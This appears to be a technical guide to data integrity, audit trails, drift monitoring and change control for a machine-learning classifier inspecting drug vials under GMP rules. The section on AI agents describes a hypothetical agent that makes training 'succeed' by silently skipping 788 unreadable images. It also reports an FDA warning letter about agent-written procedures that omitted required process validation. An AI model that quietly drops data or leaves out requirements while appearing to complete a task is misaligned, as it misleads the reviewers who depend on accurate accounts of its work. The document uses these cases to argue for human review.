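Notebooks can make a record *inaccurate*. A notebook is a document containing blocks of code that can be run in any order, with each result shown under its block. Suppose block 3 removes blurred images and block 5 trains the model. An engineer runs both, edits block 3 to keep the blurred images, and saves the notebook without rerunning block 5. A reader of the saved notebook would conclude that the model trained on the blurred images, when it did not. Notebooks are fine for exploring, but a protocol run should use a script that runs from beginning to end in the stored container.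 The script should also log the settings it actually used, since someone may have overridden the configuration file when starting the run.

Deleted runs are the most serious threat to a *complete* record. The FDA expects firms to keep all data, including obvious errors and failing results. If a firm discounts a result, it must still keep that result and the investigation that justified discounting it. For paper records, the agency also describes a method in which a firm issues numbered blank forms and accounts for every one at the end. The scheduler can do the same by numbering each run in sequence before it starts. A reviewer who finds runs 0146 and 0148 can then see that 0147 is missing and ask about it.

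Firms can extend this to individual images. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) describes a module, FG-Trac, that tracks each training example through every stage of a pipeline. It did not harm the models' performance in tests that included two medical datasets. The vial firm already gets much of this tracking from its saved image order, provided the program also logs any image it skips.

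Records are not *consistent* if the training log uses UTC and the camera log uses local time, or if one report counts missed vials and another counts missed images. Common threats to *enduring* and *available* records are cloud storage that deletes logs after 90 days and personal workspaces that IT closes when an engineer leaves. PIC/S expects firms to test regularly that they can restore archived data. The vial firm could test this by loading an old model in its stored container, scoring a few stored images and comparing the scores with the recorded ones.

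PIC/S distinguishes between falsifying records and having the opportunity to do so. Inspectors would classify an invented run log as a critical deficiency, the most serious grade. A shared account with no sign of misuse would usually get a lower grade, depending on how widespread the weakness was. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2018), FDA warning letters since 2014 have cited disabled audit trails, discarded results, records of activities that never took place, and signatures from people who had not done the review.

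### What to keep and what the firm can make again

The MHRA defines the original record as the first capture of the information plus all later data needed to reconstruct the activity fully. Firms may want to save storage by discarding data they expect to be able to regenerate, but they can regenerate some items only if training is repeatable.

| Item | Can the firm make it again? | What to keep |
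|---|---|---|
| Images, labels and the history of label changes | No | Everything |
| Downloaded network, code, container, settings, seeds and image order | Not reliably | Everything |
| Run log, including losses and errors | No, because a rerun is a different event | Everything |
| Resized, flipped or brightened images | Yes, if the software gives the same result every time | The recipe and a hash of the result |
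| Intermediate checkpoints | Only if training is repeatable and the same machine set-up still exists | Any that influenced a decision, and all of them if training is not repeatable |
| Released parameters | Only under the same conditions | Several copies in every case |
| Test scores | Yes, from a frozen model with deterministic output | The scores as first recorded |

The run log is an original record even if training repeats bit for bit. A rerun might reproduce every loss value, but it could not show who started the original run or whether someone stopped it halfway. PIC/S lists re-creation alongside alteration and deletion as a risk to data.

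If training repeats exactly, the firm can recreate a deleted checkpoint from update 14,000 with less than six hours of GPU time and confirm by its hash that it matches the original. Otherwise, deleting the checkpoint destroys the only copy of that evidence.

The vial firm has little reason to delete anything, because the checkpoints from all 59 runs would fit on one ordinary disk. At four bytes each, 25 million parameters take up 100 megabytes, and a checkpoint that also holds two running averages for each parameter takes about 300 megabytes. With 25 checkpoints per run, the 59 runs would need about 440 gigabytes.

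### Why a tracker or a repository is not an audit trail

Most machine learning teams already keep extensive records in an experiment tracker and a code repository, but neither is an audit trail by itself. The tracker collects the settings, results and files from each run. The repository, usually managed with a program called Git, stores successive versions of the code.

Paragraph (e) of the eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* requires an audit trail that independently records operators' actions. A firm has to keep the trail for at least as long as the records it covers.

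Under draft Annex 11, the audit trail would show the reason for each change, the old and new values, the date and time, and the user's role where a user has more than one. No user could edit the trail. Only an administrator with no part in GMP work could turn it off, and doing so would leave an entry. PIC/S also wants the name of anyone who authorised a change. The draft annex's details may still change, since the drafters have around 2,900 comments to work through, according to GMP Publishing.

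The audit trail needs an entry whenever someone starts, stops or resumes a run, edits a setting or a label, picks a checkpoint, sets the threshold or deletes a file. It does not need one for each of the 25,000 gradient updates, because these rules cover what people do.

Experiment trackers often don't keep records an inspector can trust. Many let an engineer delete a failed run or edit its notes without giving a reason, and they accept whatever numbers the training script sends. Administrators can usually remove entries permanently.

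Git has different weaknesses. It takes the author's name and the date of each change from the engineer's computer, where the engineer can set them to anything. An engineer can also rewrite the history, for instance by combining five changes into one, and upload the result over the old version unless the server forbids it. The stated reason for a change may be just "fix". If someone starts a run with edited code and never saves the edits to the repository, the repository contains no trace of that run.

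PIC/S warns firms not to confuse an audit trail with a change control system, and a repository is closer to the latter. *A Non-Destructive Methodological Framework for Modernizing Legacy Clinical Reporting Systems* (2026), a case study of software that produces clinical reports, shows how to use both. Report definitions are under version control, where reviewers can compare versions. A separate audit trail logs each step with its time, user and status. For each run, a manifest lists the software versions, the settings actually used, and hashes of the inputs and outputs. The vial firm could do the same and keep its tracker as a convenience for the engineers.

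The firm would also have to decide who administers the system. The FDA recommends choosing people who are not responsible for the content of the records. In a small machine learning team, the engineer who trains the model may also administer the training machine, which goes against this advice. For smaller organisations, PIC/S accepts an administrator from the production or quality department if that person uses a second, restricted account for routine work and the firm records and approves everything done as administrator.

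Even an independent administrator could alter the trail. In *What 21 CFR Part 11 §11.10(e) Actually Requires of an Audit Trail*, a post on the blog of ISPE, the publisher of GAMP 5, Buta describes a common design in which the application adds rows to a database table but never changes or deletes them. Anyone with high enough database privileges can still edit or delete a row directly, and the application cannot detect the change.

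### Hashes, chains and timestamps

The vial firm already uses hashes to compare training runs, and a hash can also reveal such an edit. SHA-256, the hash function in Buta's example, produces a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 characters. Designers of such functions aim to make it infeasible to construct another file with the same code. The firm should record which function it used, so that it can rehash its archive with a newer one if researchers find a weakness.

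Storing a hash next to each log entry gives little protection, because anyone who edits the entry can also recalculate its hash. A *hash chain* makes this harder by including the previous entry's hash in each calculation. Suppose entry 1 records the start of run 0146, entry 2 records that it missed 31 of 1,000 images of defective vials, and entry 3 records the start of run 0147:

*H₁ = hash(entry 1)*

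*H₂ = hash(entry 2 and H₁)*

*H₃ = hash(entry 3 and H₂)*

If someone changes 31 to 13, the hash of entry 2 no longer equals H₂. If they replace H₂ as well, entry 3 no longer matches H₃. A checking program that recalculates every hash in order will find the first mismatch. Buta considers this program the part to show an inspector and suggests running it every night.

However, an administrator with full access can recalculate all the later hashes too, and the altered chain will pass the check. Cutting off the last 20 entries also leaves a chain that passes. Buta writes that a chain lets a firm "mathematically prove" that nobody has modified it, but this is true only if someone outside the administrator's control holds a copy of the latest hash. A trusted timestamp provides one:

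1. Every night, the firm sends the latest hash to a timestamping authority, which is an outside service. The firm does not send the records themselves.
2. The authority adds the time, signs the hash and the time together, and returns the result, called a token.
3. The firm adds the token to the chain as the next entry and keeps a copy elsewhere.
4. Later, anyone can verify the authority's signature and check that the chain still contains the hash in the token.

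A token shows that every earlier entry in the chain existed by the time the authority signed the token. Because of step 3, an entry from Tuesday also depends on Monday night's token, so nobody could have calculated the entry's hash before then. Tuesday night's token shows that the entry existed by the end of the day. An engineer therefore cannot write an entry on Friday and pass it off as Tuesday's. An administrator can still rewrite anything added since the last token, so a firm that worries about this can send hashes to the authority every hour.

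Buta describes several practical problems. If two servers write to the chain at once, both may build on the same earlier entry and break the chain, so each server has to lock it while writing. The software must always convert an entry to bytes in the same way, or an unchanged entry may appear altered. A firm that already has years of ordinary logs should not add hashes to those existing logs, because whoever adds them could edit the logs first. It should document the date the chain began.

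The hashes that protect the log also differ from those that compare training runs. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a hash-chained record of every update in a training run and uses a separate hash for comparisons. The comparison hash covers the update number, the gradients and the parameters before and after the update, but leaves out details specific to the log. Similarly, the vial firm hashes its parameters and not the saved file.

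Other designs extend the chain to more steps or more people. *AuditWeave* (2026) puts data preparation and AI steps in one chain, which would suit a pipeline that starts with camera images. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), each person or organisation that writes to the log can sign their own entries. This would help if a contractor did some of the training.

Buta acknowledges that paragraph (e) does not explicitly require a hash chain. Paragraph (a) of the same section is a better argument for one, since it requires firms to validate their systems for "the ability to discern invalid or altered records". A firm could also meet this requirement by continuously copying its log to storage that its own administrators cannot change. Draft Annex 11 does not require a chain either, and suggests hashes only for checking data moved to an archive and for linking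 a handwritten signature to an electronic record. The vial firm should still build a chain, because the software is simple and the firm's engineers have a strong interest in what the log shows.

None of these methods ensures that a record is true. If an inspector labels a cracked vial "good", the chain will preserve that error, just as it will preserve made-up loss values. The MHRA points out that controls on data integrity do not guarantee data quality. *Auditability Is Not One Property* likewise concludes that an intact chain does not establish that the claimed training procedure produced the record. Showing that the recorded run took place requires other evidence, such as the checkpoint commitments in *SciCheck* (2026).

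### Work done by AI agents

Engineers increasingly write pipeline code with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can edit files and run commands. PIC/S allows a record to be attributed to a computerised system instead of a person, so an agent can be recorded as the author. A person still has to answer for the result. Under 21 CFR § 11.10(j), firms need written policies that hold individuals accountable for actions under their electronic signatures.

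If an agent works under an engineer's login, the record will list the engineer as the author of code they may never have read. The agent should have its own account, with no administrator rights and no way to alter the audit trail. For each change, the firm should record the agent's name and version, the instruction, who gave it, and who reviewed and approved the result. The approver should also confirm the reason for the change, because an agent can produce a plausible reason for almost any change.

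Suppose training crashes on a damaged image file and an engineer asks an agent to fix the problem. The agent changes the image loader to skip any file it cannot read. Training now finishes, but with 159,212 images instead of 160,000, and the missing 788 may all come from one camera. The code does what the engineer asked, so a reviewer who looks only for programming errors might approve it. Comparing the number of images used with the number on the approved list would reveal that some are missing.

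The FDA warning letter that Drapeau mentions, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), dealt with a much cruder case of unreviewed AI output. The letter, dated 2 April, went to a maker of homeopathic drug products in Livonia, Michigan. Investigators had visited in October 2025 and found insects, filth and leaves in several areas. The firm released products without testing them for microbes. It relied on its suppliers' certificates without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable, and it did not adequately test the identity of ingredients at high risk of containing a contaminant that has caused fatal poisonings around the world. Its quality unit did not ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. Two of its products, labelled for shingles and genital herpes, were unapproved new drugs.

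The firm told the investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had created its drug specifications, procedures and master production records, which are the approved instructions for making each product. The FDA said the firm had to review these documents for accuracy and compliance, and that failing to do so violated § 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications. The investigators also found that the firm had distributed drugs without first doing the process validation that § 211.100 requires. The firm replied that it had not known about the requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it.

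Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter, but the FDA still asked how it would verify the products already on the market. If the firm resumes production and uses AI for GMP work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent.

*FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, describes the letter as the first in which the FDA cited a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI in its GMP duties. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes an attorney's view that the letter does not mean the agency is against AI. The letter supports that view, since it sets a condition for using AI and does not forbid it.

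The Purolea case was about documents. The FDA did not mention training data, reproducibility, or any model that the firm had trained or used to inspect products, so the letter is no precedent for validating a classifier. The letter does matter if the vial firm uses an agent to write validation plans or procedures, and the same condition would arguably cover pipeline code. It also shows why reviewers have to look for omissions. They could have read Purolea's procedures line by line without noticing that process validation was missing, but comparing the procedures with Part 211 would have revealed it.

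### The record of one training run

The record below covers one of the ten runs in the vial firm's protocol. The names and values are fictional, and the table shows only the first and last characters of each hash.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | 0147, seventh of ten under protocol VP-12 |
| Started by | A. Novak, engineer, through service account train-01 |
| Approved by | M. Lind, quality unit, 9 October 2026 |
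| Start and end | 12 October 2026, 08:04 to 18:56 UTC |
| Training images | 160,000; list version 5; hash 3f9a…c21e |
| Validation dataset | 20,000 images, 1,000 with critical defects; list version 5; hash 81d0…7b44 |
| Label changes since version 4 | 37 in the validation dataset, all from "good" to "defective"; R. Costa, inspector; reason: cracks visible under microscope |
| Starting network | File received 3 August 2026; hash a07c…19e5 |
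| Code and container | Code version 5be2…d3f0; container hash c644…02ab |
| AI-written code | Change 212 to the image loader; agent version and instruction attached; requested by A. Novak; reviewed by S. Patel, 6 October 2026 |
| Machine | One GPU, serial number 0427; driver version 9.1 |
| Settings | Seed 48213; batch size 64; ten passes; learning rate 0.001; 32-bit numbers; deterministic mode on; autotuning off |
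| Interruption | Disk full at update 14,310, 13:47 UTC; A. Novak resumed from update 14,000 at 14:32 UTC; deviation D-88 |
| Checkpoints | 25, each with its own hash; final parameters e95b…4c17 |
| Result on validation dataset | Missed 17 of 1,000 defective; rejected 152 of 19,000 good |
| Decision | Chosen for testing, with the fewest misses of the ten runs |
| Audit trail | Entries 20,411 to 20,466; timestamp tokens from the nights of 11 and 12 October |

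Under draft Annex 11, the reviewer of an audit trail should be someone not directly involved in the work, and should concentrate on the riskiest entries instead of reading them all. The review should normally take place before the firm releases a batch. Every later batch will depend on this model, so the vial firm should complete the review before the model is tested. K. Brandt of the quality unit, who had no part in the run, makes these checks:

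1. *Missing runs.* Brandt matches runs 0141 to 0150 against the ten seeds in the protocol, then compares their total duration with the GPU's usage log. Unexplained hours could mean that someone trained a model without using the scheduler.
2. *Altered records.* Brandt runs the checking program on the chain and compares the result with the two tokens. Brandt also recalculates the hashes of the image lists, container, starting network and final parameters, and asks the IT department whether anyone has requested changes to the stored data.
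3. *Arithmetic.* The recorded settings give the expected 25,000 updates, which take ten hours at the usual speed. Repeating 310 updates adds about 7 minutes and the stoppage adds 45, which matches the recorded 10 hours 52 minutes.
4. *The interruption.* The log contains two sets of losses for updates 14,001 to 14,310, one from before the disk filled up and one from after. Training is repeatable on this machine, so they should match to the last digit. A difference could mean that someone changed a setting during the stoppage.
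5. *The agent's code.* Patel reviewed the change before the run began, and the log confirms that the loader read all 160,000 images on every pass.
6. *The label changes.* All 37 go in the same direction, so Brandt asks Costa how those vials came to be under the microscope. Costa had examined only vials that an earlier model had rejected and whose labels read "good".

The answer to the last question shows a problem with the new labels. Each of Costa's corrections may be right, but nobody looked for cracks in the vials that the earlier model had accepted. The cracks that model found are therefore labeled correctly, while any cracked vials it missed are still labeled good. This makes models similar to it look better than they are, and it could have affected which of the ten runs the firm chose.

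The MHRA expects a review record to state whether the reviewer found any issues, with the date and the reviewer's signature. Brandt records the problem with the labels and withholds approval. Before the firm tests any model, a second inspector will examine a random sample of the accepted vials under the microscope, and the engineers will then rescore all ten runs on the corrected labels.

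## Controlling data that change and models that are retrained

Costa's 37 label corrections changed the vial firm's stored data but left every trained model as it was. A new lamp on line 2 would brighten the images reaching the classifier without changing the stored ones. Retraining replaces the classifier, and can do so even if no image has changed. Engineers may say "the data changed" in any of these situations, and if the firm confuses them, it may retrain a model when it only needed to clean a lamp. The firm needs separate controls, with versioning for stored data, monitoring for incoming images and change control for new models.

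### Versions of the stored data

Anyone can change a dataset kept in an ordinary folder by adding or replacing a file, and the change leaves no trace. The firm should store its images where nobody can overwrite them, and make a *snapshot* for each version of the dataset. A snapshot is a list with one row per image, giving the image's hash, label and source, and the set it belongs to. Most rows of version 6 point to the same images as version 5, so the firm does not have to copy 200,000 images for each version. At 200 bytes a row, the list takes up about 40 megabytes.

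Labels belong in a separate table where people can only add rows, so that a correction never overwrites the old label. Each snapshot records which rows it used. The reason for a correction should be specific, such as "crack in neck, visible under microscope" rather than "corrected", so that the firm can find similar cases later.

The firm should also give reasons for excluding data. Suppose an engineer removes 3,000 blurred images before training, and 2,700 of them came from line 2, where the camera vibrates. The dataset looks cleaner, but it has lost many of its examples from line 2, which will keep producing blurred images. The firm should store the excluded images and count them by line.

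Each row also needs a path back to its source record. For image 5,012, the path might lead from the cropped picture used in training to the camera's original file, and from there to the camera, the time and the batch record. The FDA's draft guidance on AI for drugs describes reliable development data as "accurate, complete, and traceable". If the firm learns that a camera was out of focus throughout March, it can use these paths to list every affected image and every model trained on any of those images.

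Without such paths, people can mistake a data fault for random variation between training runs. Kayla Britt warns that defects inherited from data may look like chance variation in *You Can't CAPA What You Can't Locate*, a November 2026 Pharmaceutical Online column on corrective and preventive action (CAPA). The column is about AI systems whose outputs vary, but retraining creates the same risk. If the March images make new models miss more cracks, engineers who expect runs to differ may blame the random seed.

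### Erasing personal data

A permanent record can conflict with data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people, in some circumstances, require an organisation to erase their personal data. It makes an exception for data that the organisation must process to meet a legal obligation under EU or member state law. The firm can therefore normally keep an inspector's name in a GMP record until the required retention period ends. A duty that exists only under US law does not qualify.

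The firm would find it harder to justify keeping a training image than a test image. Under draft Annex 22, the firm would retain the actual test data, but the draft has no similar clause for training data. Suppose image 88,410 shows the face of an operator who leaned in to clear a jam, and the operator later asks the firm to delete it. If the software crops every picture to the vial before training, the firm can delete the original and keep the crop. It can still repeat the training run, because the program used only the crop, but nobody can check afterwards that the crop came from a real camera file.

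If the operator's face is reflected in the vial itself, the firm may have to delete the crop as well. It should leave the image's row in the snapshot unchanged, including the hash and the label, and record the date and reason for the deletion in the audit trail. Because the snapshot contains hashes of the images and not the images themselves, its own hash still matches the one in the training record. An inspector can confirm that the snapshot had 160,000 entries and that the other 159,999 images are unchanged, but can no longer see what the deleted image showed or check whether its label was right.

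The firm also can no longer repeat the whole run, though it can still repeat much of it. The program used the image once in each of ten passes, so the deletion affects only ten of the 25,000 updates. With a checkpoint after every 1,000 updates, at least 15 of the 25 stretches between checkpoints did not use the missing image. If training is repeatable, the firm can rerun those stretches and compare hashes. If it had to delete 100 images from different parts of the dataset, almost certainly every stretch would have used at least one of them.

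Copies of a deleted image may survive in backups or in storage that forbids deletion. The firm can prepare for this by using a separate key to encrypt each image that shows a person, and destroying that key when it has to erase the image. It should also consider whether anyone could recover the image from the model, though this seems unlikely for a classifier that outputs a single score. If the firm retrained without the image, it would have to test the new model.

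### Monitoring for drift

The FDA uses the term *data drift* for a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and the data used to develop it. Under PIC/S's draft Annex 22, a firm would regularly monitor the model's performance to catch problems such as deteriorating lighting. It would also use defined measures of drift to check that the inputs still fit the intended use. The draft does not specify a measure, an alarm limit or a monitoring frequency.

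Performance is hard to monitor on the line because nobody knows which of the accepted vials are cracked. The vial firm could keep 300 vials with known defects and send them past the camera every week. Reusing the same vials is acceptable because a frozen model cannot learn from them, as long as the engineers do not adjust anything to improve the results on those vials. The firm can calculate drift measures from every image because they do not require correct answers.

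One common measure is the *population stability index* (PSI), which lenders use to check whether loan applicants still resemble the people in the data behind a credit model. It divides the values into bins and compares the share in each bin at two times:

*PSI = sum over all bins of (a − e) × ln(a / e)*

Here *e* is the bin's share at validation, *a* is its share now and ln is the natural logarithm. A bin adds nothing if its share is unchanged and a positive amount if the share rises or falls. The formula is undefined if a bin is empty at either time, so the firm has to merge that bin with its neighbour.

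The firm calculates the average brightness of each vial image on a scale from 0 to 255. Its reference images come from normal production during validation, because defective vials are far more common in the training data than on the line. It chooses five brightness bins that each hold an equal share of the reference images. Technicians then fit a brighter lamp.

| Average brightness | Share at validation | Share with new lamp | Contribution to PSI |
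|---|---|---|---|
| Under 110 | 20% | 5% | 0.208 |
| 110 to under 118 | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| 118 to under 124 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 124 to under 131 | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| 131 or more | 20% | 35% | 0.084 |

The total PSI is about 0.40. By a rule of thumb from lending, a value under 0.1 means little change and a value over 0.25 means a large one, but those limits are unrelated to how many cracks the model misses. The firm would do better to calculate the PSI on 30 ordinary days and investigate values well above the range seen on those days. It should use plenty of images, because with five bins and only 100 images, the PSI averages about 0.04 even if nothing has changed.

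A high PSI is a reason to test the classifier, not proof that it has become worse. Suppose the classifier usually catches 297 of the 300 known defective vials, with one or two classifications changing from week to week, and catches 288 under the new lamp. The brighter light is probably washing out faint cracks. The firm should first try dimming the lamp until the images match the old ones, because retraining would give it a new model to validate. It should do this before the lamp goes into use, since the draft treats a planned lamp change as something to evaluate beforehand. The PSI is more useful for unplanned changes, such as a slowly fading lamp.

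Average brightness can stay the same while glare moves onto the neck of the vial and hides cracks there. If images from line 1 become brighter and those from line 2 darker, the share of all images in each brightness bin may hardly change, so the firm should calculate the PSI for each line. Rare changes also barely affect the PSI. If a new type of crack moved one image in 1,000 from the darkest bin to the brightest, the PSI would be only about 0.00001. No measure based only on the inputs can detect a change in what they mean, for instance if marks that used to be harmless scratches are now cracks.

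### A classifier used at the wrong site

A model can also fail because people start using it somewhere new. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, described such a case in Pharmaceutical Online in November 2026. A European drug maker had built an AI tool to classify deviations in its GMP operations. The person reporting an incident described it and answered a few questions from the tool, which then proposed a risk level and content for the corrective and preventive action. The quality team had to approve each classification.

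During a periodic review, the reviewers compared several months of classifications by site and found that the tool had rated every deviation at one site as medium or low risk. That site did packaging, but the tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, and it gave a lower rating when words such as "sterile" were missing. Some of the deviations should have been rated high risk, but each rating had looked plausible to the person who approved it. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site that was not part of its training.

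The mismatch in Bhandari's account apparently existed from the first day the packaging site used the tool, and nothing suggests that the incoming data had drifted. A drift alarm that used the site's first month as its reference could therefore have missed the mismatch, while comparing the incoming data with the training data might have caught it. Draft Annex 22 gives geographical site as one basis for dividing inputs into subgroups, and testing each subgroup before use would have been the most direct safeguard.

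Bhandari gives no figures, but a calculation shows why the comparison by site worked. If 10% of a site's deviations really were high risk, the chance of seeing none in 50 would be about 0.5%. Someone who approves one classification at a time cannot see that pattern. The pattern alone does not prove that the tool is wrong, because a packaging site may really have fewer serious deviations. Experts can check by rating a sample again without seeing the tool's answers.

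### When a retrained model needs a new test

Under draft Annex 22, a firm would put the model, the system around it and the whole process under change control before use. It would document and evaluate every change, including changes to the physical objects the model examines, and would have to fully justify any decision not to retest. The draft also calls for measures to detect unauthorised changes to the model. The vial firm's inspection computers could calculate the hash of the parameter file each time they start, and not run if the hash differs from the approved one.

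The firm's user requirements treat any model from another training run as new, so as written they would require a test even if a rerun reproduced the parameters bit for bit. The firm could reasonably exempt a model file whose hash matches that of the approved file, because the old evidence applies to an identical file. Any other retrained model needs a full performance test. The firm may not need to repeat its tests of the camera and the reject arm if the new model has the same inputs, outputs and speed.

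The US FDA's draft guidance would have manufacturers evaluate model changes through their existing change management. Depending on the extent and effect of a change, they might have to repeat some of the work that established the model's credibility. They may also have to report changes that affect the model's performance to the agency under the rules for changes to approved drugs. The site would keep its performance measures, monitoring frequency and triggers for retesting available for review. If a model is specific to one product or process, the marketing application would include a summary of this information.

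### Predetermined change control plans

Medical device makers can get permission for some retraining in advance. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), finalized in August 2025 after an earlier final version in December 2024. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) describes future changes that would otherwise need a new submission. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without another submission.

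In the December 2024 text, the FDA divides a plan into three parts. The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will manage data and retrain, evaluate and release each modified version, and sets the pass marks. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes combined.

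The protocol also states what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data, observed drift or a fixed interval. The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider when to remove old data, how to prevent malicious additions or deletions, and how to stop developers from learning too much about reused test data.

A manufacturer compares each modified version with the original device as well as with the latest version, because small losses could otherwise add up. If each version were allowed to miss 0.2 percentage points more than the last, five updates could raise the miss rate from 1% to 2% without failing any single comparison. If a version fails its pass mark, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release it. The manufacturer may retest only if an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

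The FDA's hypothetical examples show how narrow the permission is. One manufacturer retrains a patient monitor to reduce false alarms and meets the limits in its plan, so it needs no new submission. If the retrained model can also predict a patient's decline, the manufacturer cannot advertise that ability without a new submission. Another manufacturer retrains ventilator software as planned but has to use a different method for establishing the correct answers, so it needs a new submission even though its plan included the modification. Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, describes the same rule in the August 2025 version, which requires a new submission for a change that is outside the plan or cannot meet the plan's methods or criteria.

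The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar transcript, calls these plans fully optional. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a study of plans from 2023 to 2025, which found that most makers of AI-enabled devices did not use them.

The vial firm cannot use a PCCP for its classifier, because the legal provision covers devices. Even when a product combines a drug with a device, the guidance does not cover the drug part. The nearest equivalent for drugs is in Q12, a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, which aligns drug rules between countries. According to the FDA's draft guidance, a drug company could propose parts of a model as *established conditions*, which are details in a marketing application that the company can change only by following reporting rules. It could also submit a plan for changing them and agree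 in advance which changes need no prior submission.

Draft Annex 22 offers no such advance permission. The vial firm can still write a similar plan and have its quality unit approve it, which would set the pass marks before anyone sees the results. But it would have to evaluate every retrained model under change control. Its plan would also have to be stricter about automatic updates, which the device guidance allows for, because the draft annex rules out models that keep learning in critical use.

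### Separating new data from a new seed

Suppose the firm adds 10,000 training images, retrains, and sees the miss rate on the validation dataset fall from 1.7% to 1.5%. The new images may have helped, but two runs on the same images could also differ by that much. Reusing the old seed does not rule out the second explanation, because the longer list of images is shuffled differently. The runs therefore differ from the first batch onwards and may end up as far apart as runs with different seeds.

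Other differences can also distort the comparison. If inspectors corrected labels in the validation dataset between the two runs, the firm has to rescore the old model on the corrected labels. A larger training set also gives the new model more updates over the same number of passes. With 170,000 images in batches of 64, each of the ten passes takes 2,657 updates instead of 2,500, about 6% more.

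To isolate the effect of the new images, the firm can do the following:

1. Keep the code, software, machine and settings the same, and stop every run after 25,000 updates.
2. Draw ten seeds in advance for each dataset version, and train all 20 models.
3. Score them on the same images with the same labels.
4. Compare the two averages, both overall and for each line and type of defect.

At ten hours each, the 20 runs take just over eight days on one GPU. Suppose the models trained on the old data miss 1.60% on average and those trained on the new data miss 1.45%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points in each group. If miss rates follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from about 0.06 to 0.24 points. The new images therefore probably help, at least on this validation dataset. With only one run of each, the model trained on the old data would have had the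 lower miss rate about one time in seven. If the new images had made no difference, a single new model's miss rate would still have been at least 0.1 points lower than a single old model's about one time in four.

The ten runs on the old data also give the firm a baseline, which Britt argues is necessary to distinguish a fault with a findable cause from ordinary variation. If the new runs had averaged 2.3%, the right response would have been to look for a fault in the 10,000 new images rather than try more seeds.

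The decision to release a model needs a separate test, because the firm will use one model and not the average of ten. The firm should test the chosen model and the current one on the same fresh vials and examine the vials they classify differently. Suppose the current model misses 17 of 1,000 defective vials and the new one misses 15. If both miss the same six vials, the new model catches 11 that the current one misses, but misses nine that the current one catches. If all nine have cracks in the neck, the firm should investigate before release, even though the new model misses fewer vials overall.

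### Deciding what to do about a change

The table assumes that the quality unit approves each decision and records the reason for it.

| Change | What the firm does | Does the model need a new test? |
|---|---|---|
| An inspector corrects a training label | Makes a new snapshot and records the reason | No, unless the firm retrains |
| An inspector corrects a test label | Recalculates the released model's results | No, but the firm stops using the model if it no longer meets its pass marks |
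| The firm erases a training image | Leaves the snapshot unchanged, logs the reason separately, and notes which updates it can no longer repeat | No |
| Technicians fit a new lamp | Compares brightness on each line and runs the known defective vials | Yes, if the firm cannot bring brightness and verdicts back within their limits |
| A drift alarm has no known cause | Runs the known defective vials, and brings inspectors back if the model misses more of them | Depends on the cause |
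| The firm wants to use the model on a third line or with a new supplier's glass | Revises the intended use and collects vials from the new source | Yes, on the new vials before use |
| IT staff replace the GPU in an inspection computer | Rescores stored images and compares the scores | Yes, if any score differs |
| Engineers change the threshold | Recalculates how many defective vials the model accepts and how many good ones it rejects | Yes, on fresh vials, although the parameters are the same |
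| Engineers rerun training and get an identical parameter file | Confirms that the hash matches the approved one | No, if the user requirements exempt identical files |
| Engineers retrain and get different parameters | Compares the new model with the original and current ones | Yes, in full and on fresh vials |

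## Qualifying components whose making you cannot inspect

The vial firm can only control changes it knows about, and other people made much of its pipeline. The firm downloaded its starting network from a public website, and outsiders wrote its software libraries and GPU driver. It may also hire a contractor to label images, rent GPUs for training, or pay for a hosted language model to summarise deviation reports. For each of these, the firm has to work out what it can check, what it can demand in a contract and what it must accept as unknown.

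### The firm remains responsible

Under the European Commission's draft Annex 11, a firm that outsources work stays fully responsible for complying with the annex, keeping the evidence and showing it to inspectors. If the firm relies on a supplier to qualify or run a system, it should audit the supplier or assess it thoroughly, in proportion to the risk. The firm can use the supplier's validation documents, but must consider whether they cover the version it has installed. A test report for version 3.1 of the camera software is weak evidence if the line runs version 3.2.

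The draft also lists what a contract with a service provider should contain. The provider would agree to audits, support the firm during inspections, report quality and security problems, and let the firm keep control of its data if the contract ends. The contract would also cover how the provider releases new versions and whether the firm can test them first. The European Commission's 2011 annex, which still applies, is less detailed. It calls for formal agreements with third parties and lets the firm use a risk assessment to decide whether an audit is necessary.

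ISPE, the industry body behind GAMP 5, objected in its comments on the draft that in many outsourcing arrangements the third party keeps the detailed evidence while the drug maker stays accountable. This arrangement works when the third party is a contract laboratory, because the drug maker can visit it and read the files, but not when the third party is an unknown person who uploaded a model to a website.

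The vial firm has no contract with the publisher of its starting network and no right to audit it. The audit clause in the PIC/S draft of Annex 22 should not be an obstacle, because it applies when a firm relies on a supplier's qualification, and the vial firm tests the finished classifier itself. The documentation requirement is harder to meet, because Section 2.2 of the draft covers suppliers' documentation as well as the firm's own but does not mention models that a firm fine-tunes from someone else's network. An inspector could read it as covering only the fine-tuning, or the original training as well, and the FDA's draft guidance does call for information about the original training. The firm should therefore collect whatever the publisher has released and record what is missing.

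The table shows what the firm can do about each kind of part.

| Part | Inspect | Test | Require by contract | Accept as unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded model | The file, its signature and the publisher's description | The finished classifier, on fresh vials | Usually nothing | The exact training data and any hidden behaviour |
| Hosted model service | The provider's documents | Answers to fixed reference inputs | Fixed versions, notice of changes, audits | The parameters, the training data and unreported changes |
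| Open-source libraries | The source code and the record of how someone built the package | Calculations with known answers, repeated training runs | Nothing, unless the firm buys support | Faults nobody has found yet |
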